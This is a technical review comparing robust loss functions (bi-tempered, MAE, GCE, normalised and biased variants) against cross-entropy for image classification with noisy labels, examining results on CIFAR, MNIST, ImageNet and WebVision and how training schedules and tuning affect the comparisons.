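One of the cross-entropy results is probably off. If the line from 30 to 50% were straight, cross-entropy would have scored about 58.0% at 40% noise, and the gap would have been 4.6 points, in line with its neighbours. It is also possible that the score at 50% is too high and the true gap keeps growing with the noise. The table gives no error bars for any of the corrupted-label results and no number of runs, so you can't tell. (Amid and colleagues do remark that results on MNIST varied considerably more with cross-entropy, which is a good reason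 to want error bars.)

Ordinary variation between random seeds seems too small to explain the drop. In later experiments by Staats and colleagues, the published error for cross-entropy on CIFAR-100 at 40% noise implies a standard deviation of about half a point between single runs. Their network was different, however, and a deep network without batch normalisation may well be less stable. A poor learning rate or one bad run could also account for the drop. Either way, a gain of four or five points is a fairer summary of this experiment than the 9.4 points in the paper's introduction.

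### Unequal tuning

Amid and colleagues searched over learning rates in every experiment. For the bi-tempered loss, they also searched "exhaustively" over temperatures, with $t_1$ from 0.5 up to 1 and $t_2$ from 1 to 4. They don't say how many pairs they tried or which accuracy they used to choose among them. Cross-entropy has no temperatures, so they tried more settings for the bi-tempered loss.

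Trying more temperature pairs raises the best score even when all the pairs are equally good. If someone tries 20 such pairs, and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best of the 20 will beat the average by about 0.6 points. That could explain the MNIST differences at low noise, but not the four-point difference on CIFAR-100. Using the same pair at all six noise rates also reduces the effect of chance, compared with choosing a new pair for each rate.

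The search could instead have tuned settings for cross-entropy, such as the strength of dropout or weight decay, both of which affect memorisation. Amid and colleagues think the imbalance favoured cross-entropy, because researchers had spent years optimising these networks and training schedules for it, while they themselves only swapped the loss and tried some temperatures. They expected further gains from tuning everything together. In slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, Amid (2019) lists better tuning of the temperatures and re-optimising regularisation and network structure as future work.

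That argument is fair for clean data, and it makes the gain of 1.27 points on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 more interesting. It is weaker for noisy data, because the standard settings were optimised for cross-entropy on clean labels and may work badly for cross-entropy when 40% of the labels are wrong. The MNIST search also seems too narrow for the new loss. The chosen temperatures, 0.5 and 4.0, are at the edges of their search ranges, so better values may lie outside them.

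The table has no results with only one temperature changed, so it doesn't show whether the ceiling on the loss or the heavier tails improved accuracy. It also compares the new loss only with cross-entropy, although GCE had appeared the year before.

### The corrected MNIST results

The acknowledgements thank Jerome Rony "for pointing out the errors in the MNIST experiments", but don't specify the errors. The table uses the figures published alongside that note, and the conference version gives the same accuracies for 40% noise. The text describes cross-entropy's accuracy as dropping "immediately" at a much smaller level of noise, which is true of CIFAR-100, but on MNIST cross-entropy still scores 98.50% at 30% noise. That description may be left over from before the correction.

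NeurIPS (2019) published three reviews of the paper. One reviewer asked for more theoretical and empirical analysis of robustness, but none questioned the MNIST figures or the tuning of the baseline.

Other evidence suggests that plain cross-entropy can beat even the corrected baseline. Mizrahi, Yüksel and Marlen Kyzy (2021), in *[Re] Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?* re-ran the experiments of a different robust-loss paper. They trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with symmetric noise, and plain cross-entropy averaged 98.6% over three runs at 40% noise and 98.0% at 60%. The 40% result equals the bi-tempered result at that noise level, and the 60% result is higher than the bi-tempered result at 50%. Their cross-entropy results were also considerably better than the cross-entropy baseline in the original paper.

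They trained for only 20 epochs, and the learning rate fell steadily to less than a thousandth of its starting value. Training probably ended before the network could memorise many wrong labels, as in Zhu and colleagues' ten-epoch runs. The comparison shows that changing the network and schedule can make as much difference on MNIST as the 0.92 points between the two losses. It doesn't show that cross-entropy is the better loss, because the bi-tempered loss might also have done better with this schedule.

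### ImageNet without added noise

The ImageNet experiments had no injected noise. Amid and colleagues trained two ResNets for 180 epochs on the ordinary training set, which they noted already contains some wrong labels. They used a third pair of temperatures, 0.9 and 1.05, which makes the loss much closer to cross-entropy.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Bi-tempered (0.9, 1.05) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
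| ResNet-18 | 71.333 ± 0.069 | 71.618 ± 0.163 | +0.285 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.332 ± 0.105 | 76.748 ± 0.164 | +0.416 |

These are top-1 accuracies, a stricter measure than the competition's top-5. Amid and colleagues call the gains significant, but they don't say how many runs they averaged or what the error figures represent. If the figures are standard errors of the mean, the differences are about 1.6 and 2.1 times their combined error, which is borderline. The differences would be more convincing if the figures were standard deviations over several runs.

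A gain of 0.3 or 0.4 points, even if reliable, wouldn't show that the loss resists wrong labels. The advantage would also have to grow with the noise, and this experiment has only one, uncontrolled noise level. Bounded losses or softer probabilities might help slightly on ImageNet for other reasons. The experiment does show that mild temperatures don't hurt performance on a thousand classes, which is useful to know because some robust losses underfit badly.

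### The re-test on CIFAR-100

Staats and colleagues included the bi-tempered loss in their comparison of robust losses, using the temperatures that Amid and colleagues had chosen for CIFAR-100. They trained a ResNet-34 five times at each noise rate and reported the average accuracy at the end of training.

| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.88 | 69.21 | 63.07 | 46.46 | 24.69 |
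| Bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) | 76.19 | 68.40 | 61.36 | 46.15 | 26.67 |
| *Difference* | +0.31 | −0.81 | −1.71 | −0.31 | +1.98 |
| *Difference in Amid and colleagues' experiment* | +1.27 | +3.36 | +4.30 | +9.38 | – |

The errors of these averages are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 points, so the two losses tie at 40% noise and cross-entropy is clearly ahead at 20%. The temperatures were the same, so they can't explain the disagreement.

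A more likely explanation is that the two experiments reported accuracy from different points in training. At 40% noise, cross-entropy scored 6.7 points lower here than in the original experiment, although it did better on clean labels. This would be expected if the final network had memorised wrong labels that an earlier checkpoint had not. The bi-tempered loss scored 16.4 points lower. It may reach a higher peak accuracy than cross-entropy and then memorise just as much, in which case both experiments could be right about different points in training. Best and last accuracy from the same runs would settle this, but neither paper gives both for CIFAR-100.

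The bi-tempered loss's weak protection at these temperatures fits that explanation. Unlikely labels still have eight times as much influence as under GCE, which finished at 61.15% in the same comparison. On MNIST, where the bi-tempered loss did limit memorisation, Amid and colleagues had used far more extreme temperatures, 0.5 and 4.0. Staats and colleagues never tried that pair, even on Fashion-MNIST, so they did not re-test the MNIST result.

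The network and the learning rate also differed. Staats and colleagues trained every ResNet on CIFAR-100 at the same initial learning rate of 0.1, whereas Amid and colleagues searched for a suitable one. The bi-tempered loss has smaller gradients early in training and may need larger steps. For a plain fully connected network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels, Staats and colleagues found that the best learning rate was 0.005 for the bi-tempered loss and 0.001 for cross-entropy. But giving each loss its own best learning rate didn't make the bi-tempered loss robust. The two losses' accuracies stayed within half a percentage point of each other at every noise rate from 0 to 60%, and both fell from about 56% to about 27%.

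Staats and colleagues did find an advantage on other datasets. On CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer ResNet and symmetric noise, the bi-tempered loss beat cross-entropy by 0.8 to 3.1 points at every noise rate, though at 40% noise it was still almost 19 points behind GCE. On WebVision, whose wrong labels come from web searches, it averaged 63.60% over five runs and cross-entropy averaged 62.55%, with errors of about 0.15 points each. Staats and colleagues used the temperatures from CIFAR-100 without further tuning. The WebVision result is better evidence for the loss than the original ImageNet result because the gain is larger, the number of runs is known, and nobody chose the temperatures to suit the dataset.

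## Why do losses that work with ten classes fail with a thousand?

MAE learns MNIST and CIFAR-10 fairly well but barely learns CIFAR-100, even without added noise. In experiments by Staats and colleagues, it scored 84.90% on CIFAR-10 and only 6.84% on CIFAR-100, while cross-entropy scored 91.30% and 75.88%. Network size doesn't explain the failure, because the ResNet-34 that Ou and Zhang trained on clean CIFAR-100 labels fitted 99.97% of the training images with cross-entropy but only 10.32% with MAE. MAE fails because its gradients are too small at the start of training. Researchers have long known that MAE is hard to train with, and in 2026 *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* still cited this as the reason for designing new losses.

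### A pull that shrinks with the number of classes

A new network gives each of the $C$ classes a probability near $1/C$, so $p_y$ starts near $1/C$. Staats and colleagues write MAE as $2(1-p_y)$, which makes its pull on the labelled logit $2p_y(1-p_y)$, twice that of the version $1-p_y$. The pulls at the start of training are as follows.

| Classes | Cross-entropy | GCE, $q=0.7$ | MAE | MAE's largest pull divided by its starting pull |
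|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 250 |

With a thousand classes, multiplying the loss or the learning rate by a number large enough to get training started would make later steps far too large, because MAE's gradient with respect to the label's logit rises to 0.5 when the label's probability reaches one half. Staats and colleagues expect the gradients to explode in that case. Their learning-rate tests fit this, though they cover only ten classes. A fully connected network trained with MAE on clean CIFAR-10 labels scored 49.86% at its best learning rate and 11.37%, close to guessing, at ten times that rate. With cross-entropy, the same network still scored 54.65% at the higher rate.

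Staats and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of overlap between a new network's logits and the range where the loss has a useful pull. The starting logits roughly follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, however many classes there are. MAE pulls hardest on the label's logit when the label's probability is one half, that is, when $e^{z_y}$ equals the sum of $e^{z_k}$ over the other classes. That sum averages about $1.65\,(C-1)$, so the label's logit would have to be about 2.7 with ten classes, 5.1 with a hundred and 7.4 with a thousand. Many labels start close enough to this point to get a useful pull when there are ten classes. With a thousand, a starting logit of 3 gives a pull of only about 0.02, and fewer than one label in 700 starts that high.

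Bounded losses give little weight to improbable labels, but the meaning of a low probability depends on the number of classes. With ten classes, a probability of 0.001 usually means that the label conflicts with what the network has learned. But an untrained network with a thousand classes gives every label a probability of about 0.001, so the loss initially gives little weight to correct labels too.

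Normalised losses start with an even weaker gradient. Dividing cross-entropy by its sum over all labels divides the initial gradient on the labelled class's logit by about $C \ln C$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The gradient's magnitude is then 0.039 with ten classes, 0.002 with a hundred and 0.00014 with a thousand.

### Giving the label a head start

Staats and colleagues' remedy, the logit bias, is to add a constant $\epsilon$ to the labelled class's logit during training. They choose $\epsilon$ so that labels start with an average probability of 0.15. If all logits started out equal, this would require

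$$\epsilon = \ln\frac{0.15\,(C-1)}{0.85}$$

which is 0.46 for ten classes, 2.9 for a hundred and 5.2 for a thousand. Allowing for the spread of the logits, they use 0.5, 3.0 and 5.2. The calculation needs only the number of classes, so in principle there is nothing to tune. (Mixing MAE with the unhinged loss, as Lemire Paquin and colleagues do, is another way to strengthen the starting pull.)

On CIFAR-10, the bias helped at every rate of symmetric noise. At a nominal 40%, it raised MAE's accuracy from 74.08% to 87.33%, slightly above GCE and almost 22 points above cross-entropy. The results on CIFAR-100 were more mixed.

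| CIFAR-100, nominal symmetric noise | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 75.88 | 63.07 | 46.46 | 24.69 |
| MAE | 6.84 | 4.93 | 2.54 | 1.67 |
| MAE, $\epsilon=3.0$ (calculated) | 76.49 | 61.13 | 44.20 | 26.45 |
| MAE, $\epsilon=1.5$ | 74.81 | 68.30 | 55.71 | 35.51 |
| GCE, $q=0.7$ | 73.90 | 69.37 | 61.15 | 41.52 |

The calculated bias fixed the underfitting but brought back memorisation, and biased MAE then did about as badly under noise as cross-entropy. Staats and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation tends to overestimate the bias. They suggest tuning $\epsilon$ instead, which gives up the method's main attraction. Halving the calculated bias worked much better on noisy labels, but GCE still beat it at all three noise rates in the table.

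A rough calculation shows how a bias can bring memorisation back. Suppose that late in training on a hundred classes, the network gives one image's correct label a probability of 0.99 and another image's wrong label 0.0001. Under plain MAE, the correct label pulls about 100 times as hard as the wrong one. A bias of 3 multiplies the odds of both labels by about 20. The wrong label's pull grows about twentyfold, while the correct label's pull shrinks about twentyfold because its biased probability is almost 1. The wrong label now pulls about four times as hard as the correct one. With a bias of 1.5, it pulls only about a fifth as hard.

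### A thousand classes on WebVision

To test losses on a thousand classes, Staats and colleagues trained a 101-layer wide ResNet on WebVision's images from Google (just over a million). They first used the settings that earlier papers had chosen for CIFAR-100. One of the losses, NF-MAE, combines MAE with a normalised focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the network already fits.

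The table adds each loss's starting pull, worked out from its formula on the assumption that all logits start equal.

| Loss | Starting pull | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.999 | 62.55 | 79.63 |
| Bi-tempered (0.8, 1.2) | 0.063 | 63.60 | 80.66 |
| GCE, $q=0.7$ | 0.008 | 13.28 | 15.39 |
| NCE + AGCE, CIFAR-100 settings | 0.002 | 7.48 | 10.08 |
| NF-MAE, CIFAR-100 settings | 0.0005 | 1.04 | 1.17 |
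| GCE, $q=0.48$ | 0.036 | 64.85 | 80.93 |
| NCE + AGCE, recalculated settings | 0.026 | 63.90 | 80.22 |
| MAE, $\epsilon=5.2$ | 0.26 | 58.72 | 79.68 |

Every loss with a starting pull of 0.026 or more learned the dataset, and every loss with a pull of 0.008 or less failed. Among the losses that learned, a stronger starting pull didn't mean higher accuracy. The three failures are single runs, while the other figures are averages of five, but a repeat would be very unlikely to raise a score of 1.04% enough to change the result.

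These failures say more about the CIFAR-100 settings than about the losses. GCE went from 13.28% to 64.85% when one number changed. Staats and colleagues found that number without training a network, by calculating which $q$ gives about the same pull with a thousand classes as 0.7 gives with a hundred. You can get almost the same answer by hand. The starting pull is roughly $C^{-q}$, so $1000^{-q}$ has to equal $100^{-0.7}$, which gives $q=0.47$. (Their appendix puts the matched pull at 0.279, but it works out at about 0.028. The mistake doesn't affect $q$.)

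With the lower $q$, a label with a probability of 0.001 has four to five times as much influence on training, whether it is a correct label at the start or a wrong one later on. Lowering $q$ must therefore weaken protection against noise somewhat. Results on WebVision can't show by how much, because nobody knows its noise rate and it has no clean version for comparison.

MAE with a fixed bias matched cross-entropy's top-5 accuracy but was 3.8 points behind on top-1. The large bias plausibly explains this gap. When the model gives the label a probability of only 0.35, the bias raises it to 0.99, so the gradient nearly vanishes before the right class is clearly ahead. Staats and colleagues therefore lowered the bias in steps from 5.2 to 2.3 over 66 epochs, and ran this cycle three times. MAE's top-1 accuracy rose to 62.70%, about the same as cross-entropy's. GCE with $q=0.7$ reached 62.03%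 with a bias that changed during training, and NF-MAE reached 62.30%.

### Losses as weightings of examples

Ou and Zhang reached a similar diagnosis by rewriting the losses. They define the margin of an image labelled $y$ as

$$\Delta_y = z_y - \ln\sum_{k\neq y} e^{z_k}$$

A positive margin means the network's answer agrees with the label. For any loss that depends only on $p_y$, the gradient for an image points in the direction that raises its margin fastest, and the loss affects only the gradient's size. The loss therefore determines how much weight each image gets. Ou and Zhang call this weighting a curriculum because the weights change with the margins during training.

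The weights here are the pulls described earlier. MAE's weight, plotted against the margin, is a bell curve centred on zero. At the start of training, the average margin is about −2.7 for CIFAR-10, which is on the slope of the curve, and about −5.1 for CIFAR-100, which is far out in the tail, where the weight is close to zero.

*IMAE for Noise-Robust Learning* (2019) had already analysed MAE as a way of weighting training examples. According to Ou and Zhang, that paper attributes MAE's underfitting to weights that vary too little to separate clean examples from mislabelled ones. Ou and Zhang object that MAE also underfits when the labels are clean.

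In their own experiments, they scaled every loss so that its largest weight was 1, so MAE's poor result on CIFAR-100 can't come from a loss that is too small overall. They also measured the average weight per example over all of training. On clean CIFAR-100 labels, cross-entropy's average was about 300 times MAE's, and MAE scored 9.85% (3.69% in a second table). On CIFAR-10, cross-entropy's average was only 11 times MAE's, and MAE scored 91.93%, one point below cross-entropy.

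NCE underfits for a different reason. Its weights start high but drop too quickly as the margins improve. It scored 29.67% on CIFAR-100. MAE's weights start low and peak later, so each loss compensates when the other is weak, and the combination scored 68.28%. This explains why such combinations succeed better than the shaky distinction between active and passive losses does.

The weights also help explain robustness. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of which were wrong, cross-entropy gave the average clean example about half the weight of the average mislabelled one, while MAE gave it 1.3 times the weight. Compared with training on clean labels, accuracy fell by 28.5 points with cross-entropy and 10.4 with MAE. These figures come from the best of five runs, because an unlucky start can ruin a run.

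### Shifting or stretching the curve

Ou and Zhang tried two ways of moving MAE's bell curve to where the margins start. The first adds a constant to the margin, which shifts the curve. This is equivalent to Staats and colleagues' logit bias, which adds a constant to the labelled logit. The constants for clean CIFAR-100 labels are also nearly the same, at 3.1 in one paper and 3.0 in the other. The second way divides the margin by a constant, which stretches the curve in both directions.

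| CIFAR-100 | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy* | 71.33 | 39.92 | 7.59 | 40.17 |
| NCE + AUL* | 68.96 | 59.25 | 23.03 | 38.59 |
| MAE | 3.69 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 2.53 |
| MAE, shifted | 68.57 | 49.95 | 13.10 | 39.83 |
| MAE, stretched | 70.97 | 60.57 | 24.44 | 44.48 |

\* Figures from Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

Both changes remove most of the underfitting, but stretching works much better with noisy labels. Ou and Zhang suggest that the shifted curve falls too quickly once the margins improve. With equal starting weights and typical settings for noisy labels, once an image's label reaches a probability of 0.993, its weight is about 0.27 under stretching and 0.002 under shifting, so the shifted loss soon stops reinforcing correct labels.

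The improvement over plain MAE is clear. The 1.3-point lead over NCE plus AUL at 40% symmetric noise is much less convincing, because Ou and Zhang tuned the stretching separately for each noise setting and took the competing figures from another paper. Reducing underfitting also doesn't always help when noise is heavy. Stretching raised AGCE's accuracy from 49.27% to 70.57% on clean labels but lowered it from 16.03% to 14.64% at 80% symmetric noise.

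To test larger numbers of classes, Ou and Zhang trained a ResNet-50 on parts of WebVision, once for each entry in the table.

| WebVision | 50 classes | 200 classes | 400 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 66.40 | 70.26 | 70.16 |
| MAE | 3.68 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| MAE, shifted | 60.76 | 59.31 | 47.32 |
| MAE, stretched | 66.72 | 71.92 | 71.87 |

With 200 and 400 classes, plain MAE did no better than guessing. Shifted MAE fell further behind cross-entropy as the number of classes grew, while stretched MAE stayed one or two points ahead. Single runs are not enough to confirm a lead that small, but they do show that a suitably stretched MAE can learn 400 classes.

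### Longer training is a poor substitute

Long training did not bring MAE up to cross-entropy's accuracy on CIFAR-100. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a ResNet with MAE on clean labels for 2,000 epochs, and its accuracy peaked at 38.29%. With cross-entropy, the ResNet reached 39.92% after seven epochs.

They used Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients. Gradients that are equally weak for every label should hardly matter to Adam, so the uneven weighting may also be part of the problem. Under MAE, images whose labels happen to start with a higher probability get more influence, and the rest have less until their probabilities rise.

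Longer training also gives the network more time to memorise wrong labels. When Ou and Zhang extended training at a constant learning rate on MNIST with symmetric noise, the network eventually fitted the wrong labels under MAE too. They also found that raising or lowering the constant learning rate could make cross-entropy appear robust. They present both results only as graphs, but the results are enough to show that robustness doesn't depend on the loss alone.

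### Wrong labels injected into ImageNet

Researchers have to corrupt ImageNet's labels to measure how robust a loss is to a known amount of noise across a thousand classes. Few have done so, and most of them tested complete training methods rather than loss functions alone.

Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues ran an early test in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (2014). They either spread half of each class's labels over ten random classes or flipped 40% to similar classes. They trained AlexNet, a well-known early image classifier, with and without an extra layer that learns the transition matrix, which has a million entries for a thousand classes. The layer changes the predictions that go into the loss, but the loss is still cross-entropy.

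Other experiments used only 200 classes. *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels* (2018) used about 290,000 ImageNet images with a 20% noise rate, and the mislabelled images came from outside the 200 classes. *Meta Transition Adaptation for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) did test GCE as a separate loss, on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images. GCE's best score was 50.20%, so a network trained with it can learn 200 classes, though forward correction scored 54.17% in the same setting.

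Results for the full dataset with 40% symmetric noise come mainly from three papers: *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, *Robust Learning Under Label Noise With Iterative Noise-Filtering* (2019), and *Robust Temporal Ensembling for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Brown, Schifferer and DiPietro, 2021). Brown et al.'s method, RTE, combines GCE with two penalties for inconsistent predictions on altered copies of the same image. They compare it with MentorNet, which learns how to weight training examples, and SELF, which filters out suspicious labels.

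| Training method | Network | Top-1 accuracy | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | ResNet-50 | 70.21 | *A Simple yet Effective Baseline* |
| That paper's own method | ResNet-50 | 73.19 | *A Simple yet Effective Baseline* |
| Basic model | ResNeXt-50 | 56.25 | *Iterative Noise-Filtering* |
| MentorNet | 59 million weights | 65.1 | Brown and colleagues |
| SELF | 25.0 million weights | 71.31 | Brown and colleagues |
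| RTE | 25.6 million weights | 74.79 | Brown and colleagues |

Cross-entropy does surprisingly well here. The same ResNet-50 reached 76.55% when trained on the original labels, so 40% noise lowered its accuracy by only 6.3 points, compared with 29 points for Staats and colleagues' ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100. ImageNet has more than twice as many images per class, and the true label is still about 1,500 times as common as any particular wrong one. The network also trained for only 90 epochs, which may have left it little time to memorise more than a million images. Whatever the reason, a loss that undid all the damage from the noise would gain only about six points in this experiment.

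The two baselines are 14 points apart, although their architectures are about equally good on clean labels (76.55% for the ResNet-50 and 77.8% for the ResNeXt-50). The 14-point gap is far larger than the 4.6 points between RTE and the better baseline. Plain cross-entropy in one paper also beats MentorNet and comes within about a point of SELF. Comparing methods across papers is therefore nearly useless here, because how each group trained its network can matter more than the method.

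Brown and colleagues report results for GCE and cross-entropy alone on the CIFAR datasets, but not on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100 with 40% noise, cross-entropy alone scored 65.98%, GCE alone 69.73% and full RTE 76.70%, so most of the gain came from the other parts of the method. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, GCE alone was no better than cross-entropy alone (59.15% against 59.66%), yet replacing GCE with cross-entropy inside RTE lowered accuracy from 93.09% to 76.08%. Because the loss's contribution depends so heavily on the rest of the method, we can't infer it from RTE's ImageNet score.

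None of these experiments compares cross-entropy with a robust loss on all thousand ImageNet classes while keeping everything else the same. Papers on robust losses tend to base their claims about large datasets on WebVision, but Ou and Zhang note that the standard version uses only 50 of its classes, half as many as CIFAR-100. Its photographs are larger and its labelling errors are real, but having so few classes makes the test easy for bounded losses, which fail when there are many. With 50 classes, GCE at $q=0.7$ has a starting pull of 0.063, eight times what it has with a thousand.

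## How much of the advantage over cross-entropy comes from the training settings?

A training schedule can hide a robust loss's advantage over cross-entropy as well as create one. Lemire Paquin and colleagues compared cross-entropy with nine robust losses on CIFAR-100 with 40% asymmetric noise, and none of the nine beat it. When they reran five of the nine with a different learning-rate schedule, two beat cross-entropy by 16 points.

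Under heavy symmetric noise, how much of the advantage comes from the training settings depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, training plain cross-entropy better closes much of the gap. On CIFAR-100, cross-entropy's accuracy varies by 20 points between papers, but GCE beats it by a similar margin in each.

### The same losses under two schedules

Lemire Paquin and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 for 200 epochs with two learning-rate schedules, both starting at 0.1. Cosine annealing lowers the rate to zero along half a cosine wave. The one-step schedule keeps the rate at 0.1 for 190 epochs and then uses 0.01 for the last ten. Each cell below gives average accuracy over three runs, with the cosine result before the arrow and the one-step result after it.

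| Loss | Clean | 40% symmetric | 80% symmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.25 → 75.15 | 47.75 → 50.57 | 14.74 → 21.70 | 45.49 → 49.08 |
| GCE | 61.37 → 66.55 | 56.42 → 64.09 | 21.46 → 38.46 | 40.20 → 48.95 |
| Active negative loss | 70.68 → 73.11 | 61.80 → 65.09 | 28.07 → 32.93 | 45.41 → 51.98 |
| Unhinged | 74.65 → 72.45 | 59.90 → 65.58 | 20.97 → 37.11 | 42.56 → 64.84 |
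| SGCE | 74.62 → 73.43 | 63.48 → 66.65 | 31.56 → 43.89 | 41.05 → 50.88 |
| α-MAE | 73.96 → 71.61 | 65.90 → 64.35 | 29.89 → 37.20 | 42.04 → 65.01 |

At 80% symmetric noise, GCE trails the active negative loss by 6.6 points under the cosine schedule and leads it by 5.5 under the other. Switching from cosine to the other schedule improves cross-entropy by 7 points and GCE by 17, so the better schedule widens GCE's lead over cross-entropy from 6.7 points to 16.8.

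The comparison is more careful than most because Lemire Paquin and colleagues tuned weight decay, a penalty on large weights, separately for each loss. Ye and colleagues, whose public code they built on, had tuned extra regularization for their own loss but left the weight decay of the other losses unchanged. For CIFAR-100, Lemire Paquin and colleagues tried five values from 0.00001 to 0.001. They chose among them on a tenth of the training data at 80% symmetric noise, then used the chosen value for every other kind and rate of noise.

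However, other settings changed along with the schedule. With the second schedule, cross-entropy used half as much weight decay and GCE used a tenth as much. SGCE used a lower $q$ and rescaled the logits differently. For α-MAE, $\alpha$ went from 2 to 0.25, which makes the loss three-quarters unhinged. α-MAE gained 23 points under asymmetric noise, but the unhinged loss, which has no setting of its own, gained 22. The schedule is therefore the most likely cause, although no row of the table changes it alone. The second set of results also leaves out MAE, SCE and both combinations with NCE, so we don't know whether they would have gained too.

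A plausible explanation is that low learning rates help a network memorise wrong labels. The cosine schedule keeps the learning rate below 0.01 for the last 41 epochs, while the one-step schedule never goes below 0.01. Large steps keep disturbing the weights, which makes it hard to fit the wrong labels of individual images. This is an inference, because Lemire Paquin and colleagues did not count memorised labels.

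It does fit the MNIST experiments in which Ou and Zhang made cross-entropy look robust by raising or lowering a constant learning rate. A higher rate strengthens the regularising effect of training on small batches. A lower rate keeps the network from learning the correct labels so well that they stop affecting training, after which the wrong labels would have the most influence on what it learns.

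Cross-entropy scores two points lower on clean labels with the one-step schedule. A researcher who chooses the schedule that works best for cross-entropy on clean data, and then adds noise, may therefore be putting cross-entropy at a disadvantage.

### The baseline from paper to paper

Cross-entropy scores vary between papers even on the same dataset at the same noise rate, although the loss has no settings of its own. The results below are all for symmetric noise on CIFAR-100. The highest cross-entropy score at 60% noise comes from Englesson and Azizpour (2021), in *Consistency Regularization Can Improve Robustness to Label Noise*. They re-implemented several robust losses in one shared setup and noted that their cross-entropy baseline was stronger than those in earlier papers.

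| Experiment | Network and training | New label drawn from | Accuracy reported | Cross-entropy, 40% | Cross-entropy, 60% | GCE's lead at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurucu and colleagues | ResNet-34, Adam, 200 epochs, cosine schedule | other classes | not stated | 40.72 | 24.04 | 20.8 |
| Staats and colleagues | ResNet-34, rate cut at epochs 60, 120 and 160 | probably all classes | end of training | 46.46 | 24.69 | 16.8 |
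| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, cosine | ResNet-34, 200 epochs | other classes | not stated | 47.75 | 29.03 | 17.3 |
| Lemire Paquin and colleagues, one step | ResNet-34, 200 epochs, rate cut at epoch 190 | other classes | not stated | 50.57 | 35.64 | 22.8 |
| Zhang and Sabuncu | ResNet-34, 150 epochs, rate cut at epochs 80 and 120 | other classes, by their definition | best epoch on noisy validation set | 48.20 | 37.41 | 15.8 |
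| Amid and colleagues | ResNet-56, about 128 epochs | not stated | best checkpoint on noisy validation set | 53.17 | – | – |
| Englesson and Azizpour | ResNet-34 variant, 400 epochs, rate cut at epochs 200 and 300, strong augmentation | all classes | probably end of training | – | 44.42 | 20.8 |

At 60% noise, cross-entropy ranges from 24.04% to 44.42%. The two ways of drawing a new label can't explain this spread, because with a hundred classes they change the real noise rate by less than one percentage point. Englesson and Azizpour's cross-entropy baseline is higher than the best robust loss that Staats and colleagues tested at that noise rate, which was GCE at 41.52%. Taking the baseline from one of these papers and the new loss from another could therefore make the new loss look much better or worse than it is.

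At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, GCE's lead is much steadier, at 16 to 23 points, because whatever helps cross-entropy usually helps GCE about as much. This is good evidence that the lead at that noise level comes from the loss itself. At 40% noise the lead varies more, from 8.7 to 18.3 points in the four papers above that report both losses. Brown and colleagues found a lead of only 3.8 points, with a cross-entropy baseline of 65.98%.

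The results for asymmetric noise are inconsistent. At a 40% flip rate on CIFAR-100, GCE trails cross-entropy by 5.3 points under the cosine schedule of Lemire Paquin and colleagues, ties with it under their other schedule, and leads it by 1.2 to 4.5 points in the other papers that report both. The differences are small and change sign with the setup, so I would not credit GCE with any general advantage here.

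Robust losses can vary even more between experiments than cross-entropy does. On clean CIFAR-10 labels, NCE plus AGCE scores 91.08% in Lemire Paquin and colleagues' experiments and 64.70% in Staats and colleagues', while the two cross-entropy scores differ by only two points. Staats and colleagues copied the loss's settings from its original paper but trained a different network, a ResNet-32, at a learning rate of 0.1 instead of 0.01. The higher rate may explain part of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because NCE plus MAE reached 88.57% in the same experiment even though its largest gradient was about four times as large at the settings they used.

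The mismatch also changes which loss does better on noisy labels. At 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-100, NCE plus AGCE beats cross-entropy by 19 points in one paper (47.96% against 29.03%) and loses to it by 14 points in the other (10.86% against 24.69%).

### What helps plain cross-entropy

Early stopping is the simplest remedy, since accuracy peaks before the network memorises the wrong labels. Zhang and Sabuncu report accuracy at the epoch that did best on a noisy validation set, while Staats and colleagues report it at the end of training. Both tested GCE with $q=0.7$, so comparing their results at a nominal 60% symmetric noise gives a rough idea of how much early stopping matters.

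| Dataset | Cross-entropy, best epoch | GCE, best epoch | *GCE's lead* | Cross-entropy, end | GCE, end | *GCE's lead* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.29 | 91.30 | *1.0* | 78.15 | 91.11 | *13.0* |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.14 | 82.54 | *8.4* | 50.12 | 78.88 | *28.8* |
| CIFAR-100 | 37.41 | 53.16 | *15.8* | 24.69 | 41.52 | *16.8* |

The networks and learning rates also differ between the papers, so when training stopped doesn't explain the whole difference in results. But on Fashion-MNIST, GCE scores almost the same in both papers, while cross-entropy's score differs by 12 points. Most of GCE's advantage there seems to come from protecting against training for too long. On CIFAR-100, GCE's lead hardly changes, perhaps because a network trained with cross-entropy begins to memorise before it has learned the harder classes. At 60% noise, CIFAR-100 has only about 200 correctly labelled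 images per class, compared with about 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

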